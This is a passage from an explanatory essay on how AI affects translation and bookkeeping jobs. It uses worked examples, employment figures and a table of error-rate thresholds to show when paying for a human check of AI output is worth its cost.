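| What does a check cost? | More than it saves | Less than it saves | A reader of both languages | Little, and computers do part of it |
| Is there a lot of similar work? | Yes | Sometimes | Often | Yes |
| Who takes a failed case? | A representative | A developer, who must untangle it | A translator | A clerk or accountant |
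| Do customers buy more if it is cheaper? | Probably little more | Unknown | Probably, but often without a translator | Probably little more |

The answer about demand mainly affects how many jobs remain, while the other five answers affect whether AI handles the work alone. An occupation can therefore shrink even if a person still works on every case.

### Translation

Translators already work much as developers do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, software produces a draft and a translator corrects it, a process the industry calls post-editing. Whether the correction is worth paying for depends on the text.

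Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of texts and an editor catches 80 percent of those mistakes. If checking a product description costs $5 and a published mistake costs the shop $10, each check prevents an average of 40 cents in losses, so the shop should publish the description unchecked. For a hospital's consent form, a check might cost $50 and a mistake $20,000. Each check then prevents an average of $800 in losses, so the hospital should pay for it. The same AI would write the product description alone but only assist with the consent form, so a forecast based on an average for the whole occupation would be wrong about both.

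The number of interpreter and translator jobs in the United States has been falling. It was 78,300 in 2023, according to the language-industry publication Slator, and 75,300 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*. The 2025 count is 73,900, almost 6 percent below 2023. The Bureau nevertheless projects 2 percent growth by 2035.

Almost all of the recent fall seems to have been among the self-employed. Their share of the total fell from 32 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2025, or from about 25,000 people to 21,000, while the number of employees hardly changed. A client can stop sending work to a freelancer without laying anyone off, much as Klarna bought less from its suppliers. AI is a plausible cause, but the figures are not enough to show it, and they come from separate rounds of projections.

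The Bureau's reasons for expecting growth apply mostly to interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. It cites a more diverse population and rising demand for sign language on video calls. It also says computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. If the Bureau is right about interpreters but overestimates AI's limits, combined employment could stay level while translators lose work.

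Interpreting is also harder to divide between AI and a person. A person can't correct the AI's interpretation before a patient hears it without slowing the conversation, so, as in a support chat, AI would have to handle the whole exchange or stay out of it. In court, whether to use AI is partly a legal decision, because most states require interpreters to be certified.

Cheaper translation will probably lead companies to translate far more, but this helps translators only if the extra texts need a person to translate or check them. If a shop uses AI to translate 50,000 product descriptions for the first time and publishes them unread, translators get no work from it.

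### Bookkeeping

Bookkeeping looks more like customer support. A clerk records many similar invoices and payments, and an accountant can deal with the unusual ones. Demand for bookkeeping is probably inelastic, because a company doesn't send more invoices when recording them gets cheaper.

The main difference is that bookkeeping errors carry forward. A payment recorded in the wrong account affects the monthly totals and perhaps the tax return. But bookkeepers have had automatic checks for much longer than programmers. Comparing the books with the bank statement reveals a missing payment or a wrong amount, but it doesn't reveal that someone has recorded a $45 kettle for the staff kitchen as stock for sale.

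Suppose an uncaught mistake costs $40 to find and correct later, and a person can check an entry for $1. If AI gets 5 percent of entries wrong and a check finds 80 percent of the errors, checking prevents $1.60 in losses per entry, which is more than it costs. If the bank comparison already catches half of the errors, a human check prevents only 80 cents in losses, which is less than it costs. The company should then let AI record routine entries and have people look at the exceptions.

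By this reasoning, the number of clerks should fall, but accountants should still have work because they interpret the rules and sign the accounts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects 85,600 fewer clerks and 79,400 more accountants and auditors by 2035. It expects a much larger percentage fall for payroll clerks, almost 16 percent. These projections are weaker evidence than the records of AI already in use in customer support. Clerks were also losing simple tasks to ordinary software decades before language models, so even if the forecast proves right, AI may not be the main reason.

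### What changes when AI makes fewer mistakes

The table adds the translation and bookkeeping examples to the earlier ones for support and code, again assuming that a person finds 80 percent of the mistakes. The bookkeeping error rate includes only the mistakes that the bank comparison misses.

| Work | Loss from a mistake | Cost of a check | Error rate below which a check no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
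| Translated product description | $10 | $5 | 62.5% |
| Support answer | $20 | $3 | 18.75% |
| Bookkeeping entry | $40 | $1 | 3.1% |
| Code change | $5,000 | $60 | 1.5% |
| Translated consent form | $20,000 | $50 | 0.3% |

At an error rate of 5 percent, employers should leave only the descriptions and support answers unchecked. At 2 percent they could also leave bookkeeping unchecked, and at 1 percent ordinary code changes. The consent form would still need a translator until AI made a serious mistake in fewer than about one in 320 forms.

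If AI became reliable enough, it could take over software engineering tasks as it did customer support cases, starting with code where mistakes do little harm, even if the work itself stayed the same.

Human checks also become less effective as the AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who finds one mistake in every 200 changes will probably read less carefully than one who finds ten. If reviewers catch only 40 percent of mistakes in code instead of 80, the error rate below which the company should stop reviewing doubles to 3 percent. A company might then drop the check because its reviewers had become less careful, even though the AI had not improved.

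The questions give no clear answer when nobody knows how large the loss from a mistake could be. An employer can estimate the average cost of a wrong invoice from past errors, but those errors were made by human clerks, who rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. An AI that misreads a new tax rule could record a million entries wrongly before anyone noticed. Even if the average loss per entry looked small, that one failure could cost more than the checks had ever saved.

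The questions also cannot be used to predict how many developers would keep their jobs if their employers stopped reviewing code. At an error rate of 1 percent, a company could save the time its developers now spend on review, but it might use that time to build more software.
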